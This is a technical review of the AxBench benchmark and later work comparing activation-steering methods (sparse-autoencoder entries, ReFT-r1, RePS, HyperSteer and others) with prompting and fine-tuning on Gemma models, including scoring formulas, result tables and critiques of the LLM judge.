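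Wu and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate on ten concepts that also appear among the 500, but ten is too few to affect the averages much. It matters more that, for the methods that learn a direction, they chose settings by how well each method detected a concept in text rather than how well it steered. Some of these methods might have steered better with other settings.

### From a direction to a score

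The steering test has five steps:

1. The researcher takes a direction w, usually scaled to length 1, and replaces the activation h with h + αw. The strength α is a chosen factor multiplied by the highest activation for the concept on a set of texts, so a factor of 1 pushes about as far as the clearest natural example.
2. The model replies to ten Alpaca-Eval instructions at each of 14 factors, writing up to 128 tokens per reply.
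3. GPT-4o mini rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F).
4. The harmonic mean combines the three ratings into an overall score.
5. The researcher picks the factor with the best average on five of the instructions and reports its average on the other five.

The overall score of a reply is

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

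For ratings of 2, 1 and 2, the harmonic mean is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent reply that fully expresses the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. An ordinary average would give it 1.33.

The overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A reply with no zero rating scores at least 1, so we can calculate from a method's average the minimum share of its replies that scored 0. If a method averages 0.165, at least 83.5% of its replies had a zero on at least one rating.

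GPT-4o mini gives each of the three ratings in response to a separate prompt and has to write an explanation before each number. Wu and colleagues had tried a single prompt for all three, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model can otherwise score well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the request. The instruction rating measures only whether the reply is on topic, so a wrong or useless reply can still get a 2.

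The paper includes several replies from the 9B model to a request to explain natural selection. The concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences".

| Method | Reply | C | I | F | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Explains natural selection warmly, comparing nature to a sculptor | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| SAE, factor 4 | Reviews natural selection as if it were a successful event with attendees | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
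| ReFT-r1, factor 1 | Describes a meadow of joyful creatures and explains little | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| ReFT-r1, factor 0.2 | Compares natural selection to children in a playground | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In another reply, steered with ReFT-r1 at a factor of 1.2, the model wrote about laughter and picnics and never mentioned natural selection. The printed ratings are again 0, 2 and 1, though the text is full of the concept and ignores the instruction. Either the judge made a serious mistake or somebody copied the ratings from the previous example.

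These replies also show why the strength of the edit matters. At 0.2 the edit was too weak to introduce the concept, and at 1.2 it was so strong that the reply lost the subject. Across all concepts, increasing the strength always lowered the instruction rating. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose at first and then also fell.

Jørgensen and Hansen say the procedure uses one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose the strength factor separately for each method and concept. Suppose a direction averages 0.6 at a factor of 1 and 0.9 at a factor of 2 on the first five instructions. The researcher chooses 2 and reports the direction's average on the other five, perhaps 0.7. Reporting the 0.9 would reward luck, since it is the best of 14 noisy averages. Five instructions are still few for choosing a factor, and a bad choice lowers the score. Prompting and fine-tuning avoid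 this risk because they have no factor to choose.

### Directions from labelled examples

The SAE method adds the decoder row of the entry whose description defines the concept. The SAE-A variant instead uses the training examples to choose an entry. It computes each entry's highest activation on every example and keeps the entry that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it.

Five other methods calculate or train a single direction for each concept. Difference-in-means and the linear probe work as described earlier. PCA uses the direction along which the activations on the concept's examples vary most. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) pairs activations at random, takes their differences and finds the main direction of those differences. The supervised steering vector (SSV) method trains a vector that, when added to the activations, makes GPT-4o mini's replies more probable.

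In ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), Wu and colleagues' own method, a single direction w serves for detection and steering. The detection score of token i is

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

where hᵢ is the activation at that token and ReLU sets negative values to zero. During training, the method edits every activation in the text by the same amount:

hᵢ → hᵢ + m w, where m is the mean of the k highest detection scores

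Suppose a text has five tokens with detection scores of 0, 0, 3, 1 and 5, and k is 2. Then m = (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, so the method adds 4w to the activation at each token. Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(next token of the reply, after the edit) + λ × (sum of the detection scores outside the top k)

The first term is small when the edited model gives a high probability to a reply that contains the concept. The second term pushes the remaining detection scores towards zero, and in the example it equals λ × (0 + 0 + 1) = λ. The direction therefore has to both respond to a few tokens that express the concept and make the model write about it. For the steering test, the researcher replaces m with the chosen strength α.

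ReFT-r1 may not need all 144 examples. In a test on ten concepts with 6 to 144 examples, its steering score stopped improving beyond a certain number of examples.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Wu and colleagues compared these methods with full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning). LoReFT is technically close to the steering methods because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns small edits to its activations. Unlike them, it can use more than one direction and edit several layers. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, and the claim that fine-tuning beats steering depends partly on this choice.

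For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini writes a prompt that tells the model being steered to include the concept even where it seems out of place, and may add examples. The prompt for positive sentiments suggested that a reply about the weather could mention how a sunny day brings joy, and that one about work could focus on good teamwork. This is more elaborate than just asking for the concept, but it involves no training and no testing of several prompts to pick the best.

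### Steering scores

The table gives mean overall scores on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column is the win rate against the SAE, which is the share of concepts on which a method scored higher than the SAE, counting a tie as half a win.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
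| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning* | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
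| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| SSV | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

*On the 2B model and the first 20 concepts only.

The values above come from the paper's table, where they match the average of the four settings. The paper's main text gives different win rates for ReFT-r1 (88.0%) and difference-in-means (61.6%).

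Prompting was the best method overall, but its scores were still far below the maximum of 2. On the 2B model, at least a quarter of the prompted replies must have received a zero on one of the ratings.

The prompting baseline does not use a layer, so its scores in the two columns for each model differ only because of the choice of concepts and chance. On the 2B model, they differ by 0.033. A gap of this size between two methods is therefore little evidence that one is better, and prompting and LoReFT were about equal on this model.

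Prompting was well ahead on the 9B model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07, while LoReFT's rose only from 0.71 to 0.77. LoRA fell from 0.64 to 0.59 and ReFT-r1 from 0.57 to 0.52, so prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 roughly quadrupled. The SAE stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17. This is weak evidence about larger models, because AxBench tested only two models and used different concept lists for them.

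ReFT-r1 was the only single-direction method to come close to fine-tuning. It beat LoRA at layer 20 of the 9B model, and it scored higher at the earlier layer of each model. At any given instruction rating, it also had the highest concept rating of the steering methods, so its advantage does not depend on a particular steering strength.

Wu and colleagues think that learning detection and steering together may be the key to further progress. SSV's failure seems to support them, because SSV, like ReFT-r1, trains on the probability of replies with the concept but has no detection part. However, they also fixed the length of w at 1 for ReFT-r1 but not for SSV, which they found hard to steer with under that constraint. Removing the detection part from ReFT-r1 while keeping its scaling would be a cleaner test.

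Difference-in-means scored higher than the SAE in all four settings. Its lead was substantial at the earlier layers but only 0.027 and 0.018 at the later ones. At layer 31 of the 9B model, it had a win rate of 52.2%, so the two were nearly even.

Methods that detected concepts well did not always steer well. The linear probe was among the best methods in AxBench's detection test, yet it steered worse than the SAE. SAE-A, which picked entries by how well they detected the concept, steered slightly worse than the SAE entries picked by their matching description. A direction may correlate with a concept because it represents something that usually accompanies the concept, in which case adding the direction to the activations may not produce the concept.

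### New concepts and a second model

In two additional experiments, Wu and colleagues did withhold the concepts themselves. After training ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 concepts in each model, they fine-tuned a language model to predict a concept's direction from its description, leaving out the 500 test concepts. This system can produce a direction for a new concept from its description, without any examples.

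At layer 20 of the 2B model, the predicted directions scored 0.415, compared with 0.509 for directions trained on examples of each test concept. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the scores were 0.466 and 0.630. The predicted directions still beat difference-in-means, which scored 0.178 and 0.322 despite using 144 examples of every concept. ReFT-r1's directions evidently share enough structure that a new one can be predicted from a concept's description, at least for concepts from the same kind of list.

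The other experiment transferred directions between the two models. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on the same concepts in both models and fitted a linear map, with an offset, between the two sets of directions, again excluding the 500 test concepts from the fitting. Directions mapped from the 2B to the 9B model scored 0.541, and those mapped the other way scored 0.444. Each score was about 86% of the score for directions trained in the target model.

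The paper claims that the mapped directions outperform other methods, "including fine-tuning", but its own results do not support this. In the same settings, LoRA scored 0.602 on the 9B model and 0.641 on the 2B model, and LoReFT scored higher than LoRA on both. The finding that a simple map preserves most of the steering effect does not depend on that claim. Both models belong to the Gemma 2 family, so a simple map might work less well between unrelated models.

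### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison with prompting "can seem unfair". Google trained these versions of Gemma to follow instructions, and the prompting baseline is an instruction. That training did not prepare the models to work with altered activations. They describe steering as a controlled form of damage and consider prompting hard to match for this reason. Prompting's higher scores on the larger model fit this explanation, since a more capable model may be better at following an unusual request without losing track of the question.

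Researchers have proposed steering as an alternative to prompting and fine-tuning for controlling models, and AxBench tests that proposal. To be useful for this purpose, steering has to outperform those methods or do something they cannot, regardless of why prompting does better. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that the prompting result matters for most practical applications.

The prompting score is much less relevant to whether a direction represents a concept, because a prompt can make a model write about baseball without showing where the model represents baseball. A better comparison for that purpose is between methods that add one direction at the same layer. In that comparison, the SAE also lost to ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, but it beat PCA, LAT, the probe and SSV.

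Steering may be useful for suppressing concepts even if prompting remains better at adding them. AxBench originally tested whether methods could add a concept, which a user can simply request. Suppressing a concept is a different problem if the user is trying to bring it back. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up from the AxBench team, introduced RePS, a training objective that teaches a model to prefer some replies over others, for both adding and suppressing concepts. When used for suppression, RePS withstood attacks in the user's prompt that broke defences written as prompts.

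Later supervised methods have also narrowed the gap with prompting on the original test. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also lists steering scores, gives RePS an average of 0.720. RePS beat prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model, by 0.756 to 0.698, but was behind in the other three settings. HyperSteer, which uses a hypernetwork to produce steering vectors, is listed first with 0.917, ahead of prompting's 0.894. But HyperSteer's average covers only layer 20 of each model, where prompting averages 0.903, so the two methods are about level.

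The comparison may also be unfair because GPT-4o mini wrote the steering prompts, wrote the positive training examples and rated the replies. If a concept's description is vague, GPT-4o mini may give higher ratings to replies that follow the interpretation it used in the prompts and examples. This would help prompting and the supervised methods but not the SAE, whose directions existed before any of that text. Jørgensen and Hansen also had a small group of Danish bachelor's students rate replies. The students gave higher scores than GPT-4o mini on some of the ratings. There was no clear sign that GPT-4o mini favoured particular methods, but the trial was too small to settle the question. Jørgensen and Hansen also found replies that matched the concept but got a concept rating of 0.

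### How much of the SAE result is about SAEs?

A wrong or shallow description hurts the SAE more than its competitors. Suppose an entry responds to baseball but its description mentions only numbers. Prompting and the supervised methods will steer the model toward numbers, because their prompts and examples are based on the description. The SAE will make the model write about baseball, and that text will get a concept rating of 0. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE's low score to such descriptions.

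The win rates suggest that the SAE's failures were concentrated on certain concepts. At layer 20 of the 2B model, SSV averaged 0.001, so it must have scored zero on almost every concept. Its win rate against the SAE was 32.0%, and nearly all of that must come from ties at zero, which count as half a win each. The SAE therefore also scored zero on about 64% of the concepts, with all five test replies failing. To reach its overall average of 0.151, it must have averaged about 0.42 on the rest. Bad descriptions, entries that have no effect on the output, concepts too vague for anyone to express, or badly chosen strengths would produce this pattern.

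Another caveat applies only to the 2B model. No SAEs were available for its instruction-tuned version, so Wu and colleagues steered that version with SAEs trained on the base version, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions and may have different activations. But the SAE scores were almost the same on the 9B model, which did have instruction-tuned SAEs. If the mismatch were the main problem, the scores should have been noticeably better on the 9B model, unless its size or its different concepts cancelled out the gain.

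The type of edit does not explain the low score either, at least with these entries. Other researchers often clamp an entry, setting it to a fixed value instead of adding its direction. Wu and colleagues tried this and got an average score of 0.088, about half the score for addition. Clamping scored higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, but still lower than addition on the 9B model.

SAE-A was meant to depend less on descriptions, because it chooses entries using the same examples that the supervised methods receive. But it chooses them for detection, so its score of 0.157 is only weak evidence that the dictionary is at fault. As with the classifier in RAVEL, another selection method might find better entries for steering in the same dictionaries.

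## Later attempts to reverse the AxBench steering result

Wu and colleagues steered with the SAE entries whose descriptions defined the benchmark's concepts, whether or not those entries had much effect on the model's output. This may be one reason the SAE averaged only 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Several researchers have since tried to raise the SAE's score by choosing entries more carefully. Others have looked for better ways to train a steering vector without SAEs.

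### Detecting a word and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish entries that respond to a word from entries that make the model write it. For each entry, they first list the 20 tokens that it promotes most. They find these by multiplying the entry's decoder row by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into logits. Two scores use this list:

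Input score = share of the entry's top-activating tokens that are on the list

Output score = P(with the edit) − P(without the edit), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

To compute the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the entry. Here p is the next-word probability of whichever listed token the model ranks highest, r is that token's rank, and V is the vocabulary size. The score is close to 1 if the edit makes the model almost certain to continue with a listed token, and close to 0 if it promotes none of them.

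One entry in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model mostly repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The later layers evidently use this entry as a sign that the model has just read "primary", and predict what usually follows. An entry for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was amplified to a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

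Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 entries in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern reversed, and few entries scored high on both. Descriptions based on the texts that activate an entry are therefore a poor guide to what it will make the model write.

### How much filtering helped

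Arad and colleagues then reran the SAE part of AxBench on the 9B model and removed entries with low output scores. The scores of the other methods in the table come from the original benchmark.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
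| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the SAE scores in AxBench. The strictest filter raised the score of their own unfiltered run by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, the unfiltered run already accounted for three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470.

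They suggest that a new sample of instructions or an unstable judge caused this difference. Their appendix describes three changes that could matter. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini. They matched the instructions to the type of concept, with math problems for mathematical concepts, which makes it easier for a reply to include the concept and stay on topic. They also averaged each rating over the five test replies before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues first took the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings.

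The order of averaging can make a large difference to the score. Suppose one reply is rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings before averaging across replies, so both replies score 0 and the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2, although neither reply both expressed the concept and followed the instruction. Averaging the ratings first never gives a lower score than AxBench's order.

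Arad and colleagues did not rerun ReFT-r1 or LoRA under the new conditions, so the SAE's lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is uncertain. They write that the SAE at layer 20 reached 90.7% of the best score among comparable methods, but this percentage is relative to LoRA's score. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and the SAE reached 87% of ReFT-r1's score.

Filtering also changes which concepts count. Every AxBench concept belongs to one SAE entry, so dropping an entry also drops its concept from the SAE's average, while the published scores of the other methods still cover all 500. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. It keeps only the AxBench concepts on which the replies were fluent and relevant enough. Raising the threshold to 1.5 increased the average gain from steering with PCA from 96% to 119%. The average rose only because the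 stricter threshold removed concepts that PCA handled badly.

The output score is still useful to a researcher who wants some entries that work. It requires no labelled texts and takes about six seconds per entry. It is less useful to someone who needs a particular concept and finds that the matching entry has a low score.

### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe an entry from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering by running a smaller version of AxBench on 100 entries from each SAE.

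They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE of every pair steers better and −1 if it always steers worse. τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The link was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active entries per token, where τ was 0.54, and there was no clear link among those with 320 or more. These figures compare whole dictionaries, so they do not show whether an interpretable entry steers better than other entries in the same dictionary.

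Wang and colleagues also propose their own way to choose entries. They amplify one entry and measure the change in

C = −(average of log p over the k most likely next tokens)

A large change in either direction means the entry has a strong effect on the next word, whatever its label. Choosing entries by this change raised the mean steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B. Choosing them by Arad and colleagues' output score gave 0.233, 0.255 and 0.292 on the same three models.

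These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues tested several groups of highly ranked entries and kept the one that steered best for each SAE. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the means above differ by only 41%, 13% and 37%. The higher figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs.

They conclude that interpretability and steering are no longer linked among the best entries, because the τ between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from selection is −0.069. But an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. If interpretable SAEs start from higher scores, their gains could be unremarkable even if their selected entries still steer best. Comparing interpretability with the scores after selection would be a more direct test.

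*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that steering with more of the top-ranked entries at once eventually stops helping or makes results worse, with every ranking method it tests. This happens because some highly ranked entries have little effect or the opposite effect.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange. Their method finds entries that match these tags and then tests whether the entries can steer:

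1. They run Gemma 2 9B on the posts of one forum and record, for every SAE entry, the share of a post's tokens on which it is active.
2. They treat each entry as a classifier. It assigns a tag such as "baseball" to a post if this share exceeds a threshold.
3. They score every pair of an entry and a tag, trying thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and keeping the best result.
4. They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and entries with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best pairs.
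5. They clamp each chosen entry to 20 different strengths and have the model answer 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions at each strength.

The score in the third step is a calibrated version of F1, a standard measure that penalises a classifier both for false alarms and for missed cases:

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN), where c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP counts the correctly tagged posts, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is a fixed share that makes rare and common tags comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, so the score estimates what F1 would be if every tag occurred in one post in a thousand.

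Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and an entry finds 60 of them but also marks 5 others. The ordinary F1 is 120 / (120 + 5 + 40) = 0.73. Because the tag occurs in 1% of posts, c is about 10, and the calibrated F1 is 120 / (120 + 50 + 40) = 0.57. The heavy penalty for false alarms favours high thresholds, which a post passes only if the entry is active on much of it. Jørgensen and Hansen think this helps because people often leave secondary topics out of their tags. But calibration may not be essential, since ordinary F1 also seemed to work well once they raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50.

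They chose the strength separately for each pair. In each round of cross-validation, they picked the strength that scored best on 15 instructions and tested it on the other 5. They repeated this procedure 10 times with different splits. AxBench also tunes the strength for each concept, but on only 5 instructions.

Steering with the selected entries scored better than the SAE had in AxBench. On several forums, it came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA but remained below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had left layer 17 and four of the eleven forums out of their tuning, so the improvement isn't limited to the data they used to develop the method. It may still depend on the model, because they did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the public Llama Scope SAEs.

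### Different concepts for the SAE and for LoRA

Jørgensen and Hansen compared the SAE's score on their Stack Exchange tags with LoRA's score on the AxBench concepts. They did not train LoRA on the tags, which differ from the AxBench concepts in ways that favour the SAE.

One difference between the studies is how they chose their concepts. Wu and colleagues fixed theirs before testing any method, and many of the underlying dictionary entries turned out to be useless for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen searched dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for those that best matched any tag on a forum, and tested only the 50 best pairs of entry and tag. Their result shows that the dictionaries contain entries that steer well, but not how often they have one for a concept that somebody needs, whereas LoRA can train on any concept for which there are examples.

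The tags are also simpler. A model can more easily write about dinosaurs or alcohol than about "statements about the nature and condition of entities". Prompting, too, scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA would probably also have scored higher on the tags, in which case the SAE would still be behind it.

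Simpler labels cannot explain all of the SAE's improvement, though. With Neuronpedia's labels, the SAE scored far below prompting on the concept rating, but the new labels closed most of that gap. If they had only made judging easier, both methods should have gained about equally, unless prompting was already close to the maximum rating. The SAE's larger gain suggests that the new labels describe the effects of their entries more accurately.

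The ablations, in which Jørgensen and Hansen removed or replaced parts of their method, support this only in part. When they restored the Neuronpedia labels of the entries their method had selected, those entries still steered better than random ones with Neuronpedia labels, so some of the improvement comes from choosing better entries rather than from better labels.

Removing the output score made results only slightly worse. This is surprising because the rest of the selection depends only on which texts activate an entry, and Arad and colleagues had found that this poorly predicts which entries steer well. The two studies may have selected different kinds of entries. An entry that is active throughout a post about baseball probably represents the topic, whereas the entry for "primary" responded to a single word.

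SAEs with more active entries per token steered about as well as very sparse ones, so sparsity doesn't seem to explain why the SAE did so much better here than in AxBench. Sparsity was a possible explanation because the main experiments used SAEs with only about 10 active entries, and Wang and colleagues had found a closer link between interpretability and steering in sparse SAEs.

A fairer comparison would fix a list of tags in advance and give every method the same posts. If the SAE had no suitable entry for a tag, that tag would count as a failure instead of dropping out of the average. Ideally, the list would not come from an SAE or from a search for good entries. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking its concepts from SAEs, which makes many of the concepts very narrow, and for sampling its test instructions instead of designing them to test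 particular concepts.

### Errors by the judge

All of these scores depend on a language model's ratings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues checked their judge by having five people each rate 30 steered replies from the 9B model. The judge agreed with people only moderately, about as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57). Averaging over 500 concepts removes most of the random error in the ratings, but it would not remove any consistent preference the judge had for one method's style.

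The student trial by Jørgensen and Hansen gave no clear sign of such a preference. They also print four replies that got a concept rating of 0 although the concept, or something close to it, was present:

- With the "training" entry, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means the growth of muscle.
- With the "cavalry" entry, it explained what "the horse is ready to eat" means when asked about a chicken.
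- With the "spain" entry, it wrote a piece of code with a comment in Spanish.
- Another reply calculated a restaurant tip in gold, silver and bronze medals.

Correcting these ratings would change only the horse reply's overall score, which would be at least 1 because the reply had a 1 for both fluency and relevance. The replies about the house, the code and the tip each had a 0 for fluency or relevance, so their overall scores would still be 0. The examples meant to show ordinary results include a similar case, in which a biography of Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows got a concept rating of 0 for ornithology.

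Jørgensen and Hansen picked these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often the judge makes such mistakes or whether it makes them more often with SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest adding a few rated examples to the judge's instructions, which currently contain none.

### Training a vector on pairs of replies

Supervised methods avoid the search for a suitable entry because they learn a vector for each concept. The methods in AxBench learned from replies that contained the concept. RePS, the preference-based method from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, also uses an ordinary reply to the same instruction. If c is the reply with the concept, n the ordinary reply, and |c| and |n| their lengths in tokens, RePS calculates

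Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|c|) log p(c) − (1/|n|) log p(n), with the vector added

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|n|) log p(n) − (1/|c|) log p(c), with the vector's direction removed

L = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is small if the model prefers the reply with the concept when steered, and the ordinary reply when the direction is missing. The weights β⁺ and β⁻ are at least 1 and grow if the unedited model finds the preferred reply much less likely than the other one. This matters because a reply that mentions baseball in an answer about tax law is very unlikely to begin with. An older preference method, BiPO, keeps the steered model close to the original one, and its vectors scored only about 0.2.

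The table compares RePS with prompting and with a vector trained only to make the reply that contains the concept more likely. The last two columns are for newer and larger Gemma 3 models.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
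| Vector, ordinary loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

On the 2B model, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS beat prompting at both layers. No method beat prompting on the larger models. The best vector reached 83% of the prompting score on the 9B and 12B models and 82% on the 27B model. The two Gemma 3 models (12B and 27B) were tested on only 100 concepts, with replies of up to 768 tokens instead of 128, so their higher scores do not show that larger models are easier to steer.

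Much of the progress came without the preference loss. With the ordinary loss, the new vector scored 0.788 at layer 20 of the 9B model, whereas AxBench's supervised steering vector, trained with a similar objective, scored 0.024. The new version trains with randomly chosen steering strengths, and its hyperparameters were tuned by searching 72 combinations for each method and loss. Using RePS, the preference loss, added 0.104. The result also weakens Wu and colleagues' suggestion that a vector should learn to detect and steer at the same time, because the new vector has no detection part and still beat ReFT-r1 in all four settings, even with the ordinary loss.

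### Writing a vector from a description

RePS still needs a new training run for every concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains one hypernetwork to produce the vectors for all concepts. The hypernetwork, a modified copy of Gemma, reads a description of the concept and outputs a vector to add to the steered model's activations. It was trained on about 16,000 AxBench concepts, with 72 instructions each, to make the steered model give the replies written by GPT-4o mini.

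They built three versions. The simplest takes only the concept's description as input, so it produces a single vector for each concept. The second also takes the user's instruction. The third uses attention over the activations that the steered model computes for that instruction. The last two can therefore produce different vectors for the same concept when the instruction changes.

Sun and colleagues could test concepts that were absent from training because their method needs only a description of the concept. The table gives scores at layer 20 for 500 seen and 500 unseen concepts, all tested with new instructions.

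| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with instruction | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

The best version of HyperSteer matched prompting on concepts seen in training, but on unseen concepts it reached 80% of the prompting score on the 2B model and 86% on the 9B model. Prompting needs no training on any concept, so the unseen concepts are the fairer comparison for someone who wants to steer towards something new. HyperSteer's first place on Stanford NLP's leaderboard is based on its results for seen concepts.

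HyperSteer's scores on unseen concepts are still higher than the 0.509 and 0.630 that ReFT-r1 achieved after training on examples of each test concept. They also rose steadily as Sun and colleagues multiplied the number of training concepts, while the computation needed per concept fell. To reach the same loss, ReFT-r1 needed about 666 trillion operations per concept, while a curve fitted to HyperSteer's operation counts levels off at about 88 trillion.

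The best version is weaker evidence of how the model represents concepts than a single fixed direction would be. For the 2B model, the hypernetwork has about as many parameters as the model it steers, and its input includes both the concept and the current instruction. It can therefore combine the two, as a model does when it processes a prompt. The version with one vector per concept is closer to what AxBench originally tested, and it scored well below prompting even on seen concepts.

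The training data may also have helped. Training on replies written by GPT-4o mini gave better results than training on replies written by Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues suspect that Gemma's replies were worse or that GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, gives higher scores to text like its own. Such a bias would give any method trained on GPT-4o mini's replies an advantage over prompting, because the prompted Gemma has not been trained on them.

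### Prompting and steering in 2026

PrOSV, a method that edits activations only on the prompt's tokens, has the most favourable result for steering on a larger model. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) introduced the method and tested it on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 32B. On the Qwen model, PrOSV scored 1.102 and prompting scored 1.06, according to *Concept Steering on AXBENCH D_L32^Q32B*, a Wizwand page that collects published results.

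This lead of 0.042 was measured on 100 concepts and may be due to chance. When the researchers checked their prompts on Gemma 2 9B, they got an average of 1.079 with a standard deviation of 0.23. If 0.23 is the spread between concepts and the spread for Qwen is similar, the standard error of a difference between two independent averages of 100 concepts is about 0.03. Testing both methods on the same concepts may reduce this error somewhat. On Gemma 2 9B, Wizwand's *Concept Steering on AXBENCH D_L20^G9B* lists PrOSV at 0.905, slightly above RePS at 0.892 and well below prompting.

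*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a small "shift adapter" steers Gemma 2 2B nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning on the 500 AxBench concepts. It uses a stricter tuning procedure, in which the learning rate for each concept depends only on results for the other 499. The training examples still include the concept itself, so the concept is held out only from the choice of settings.

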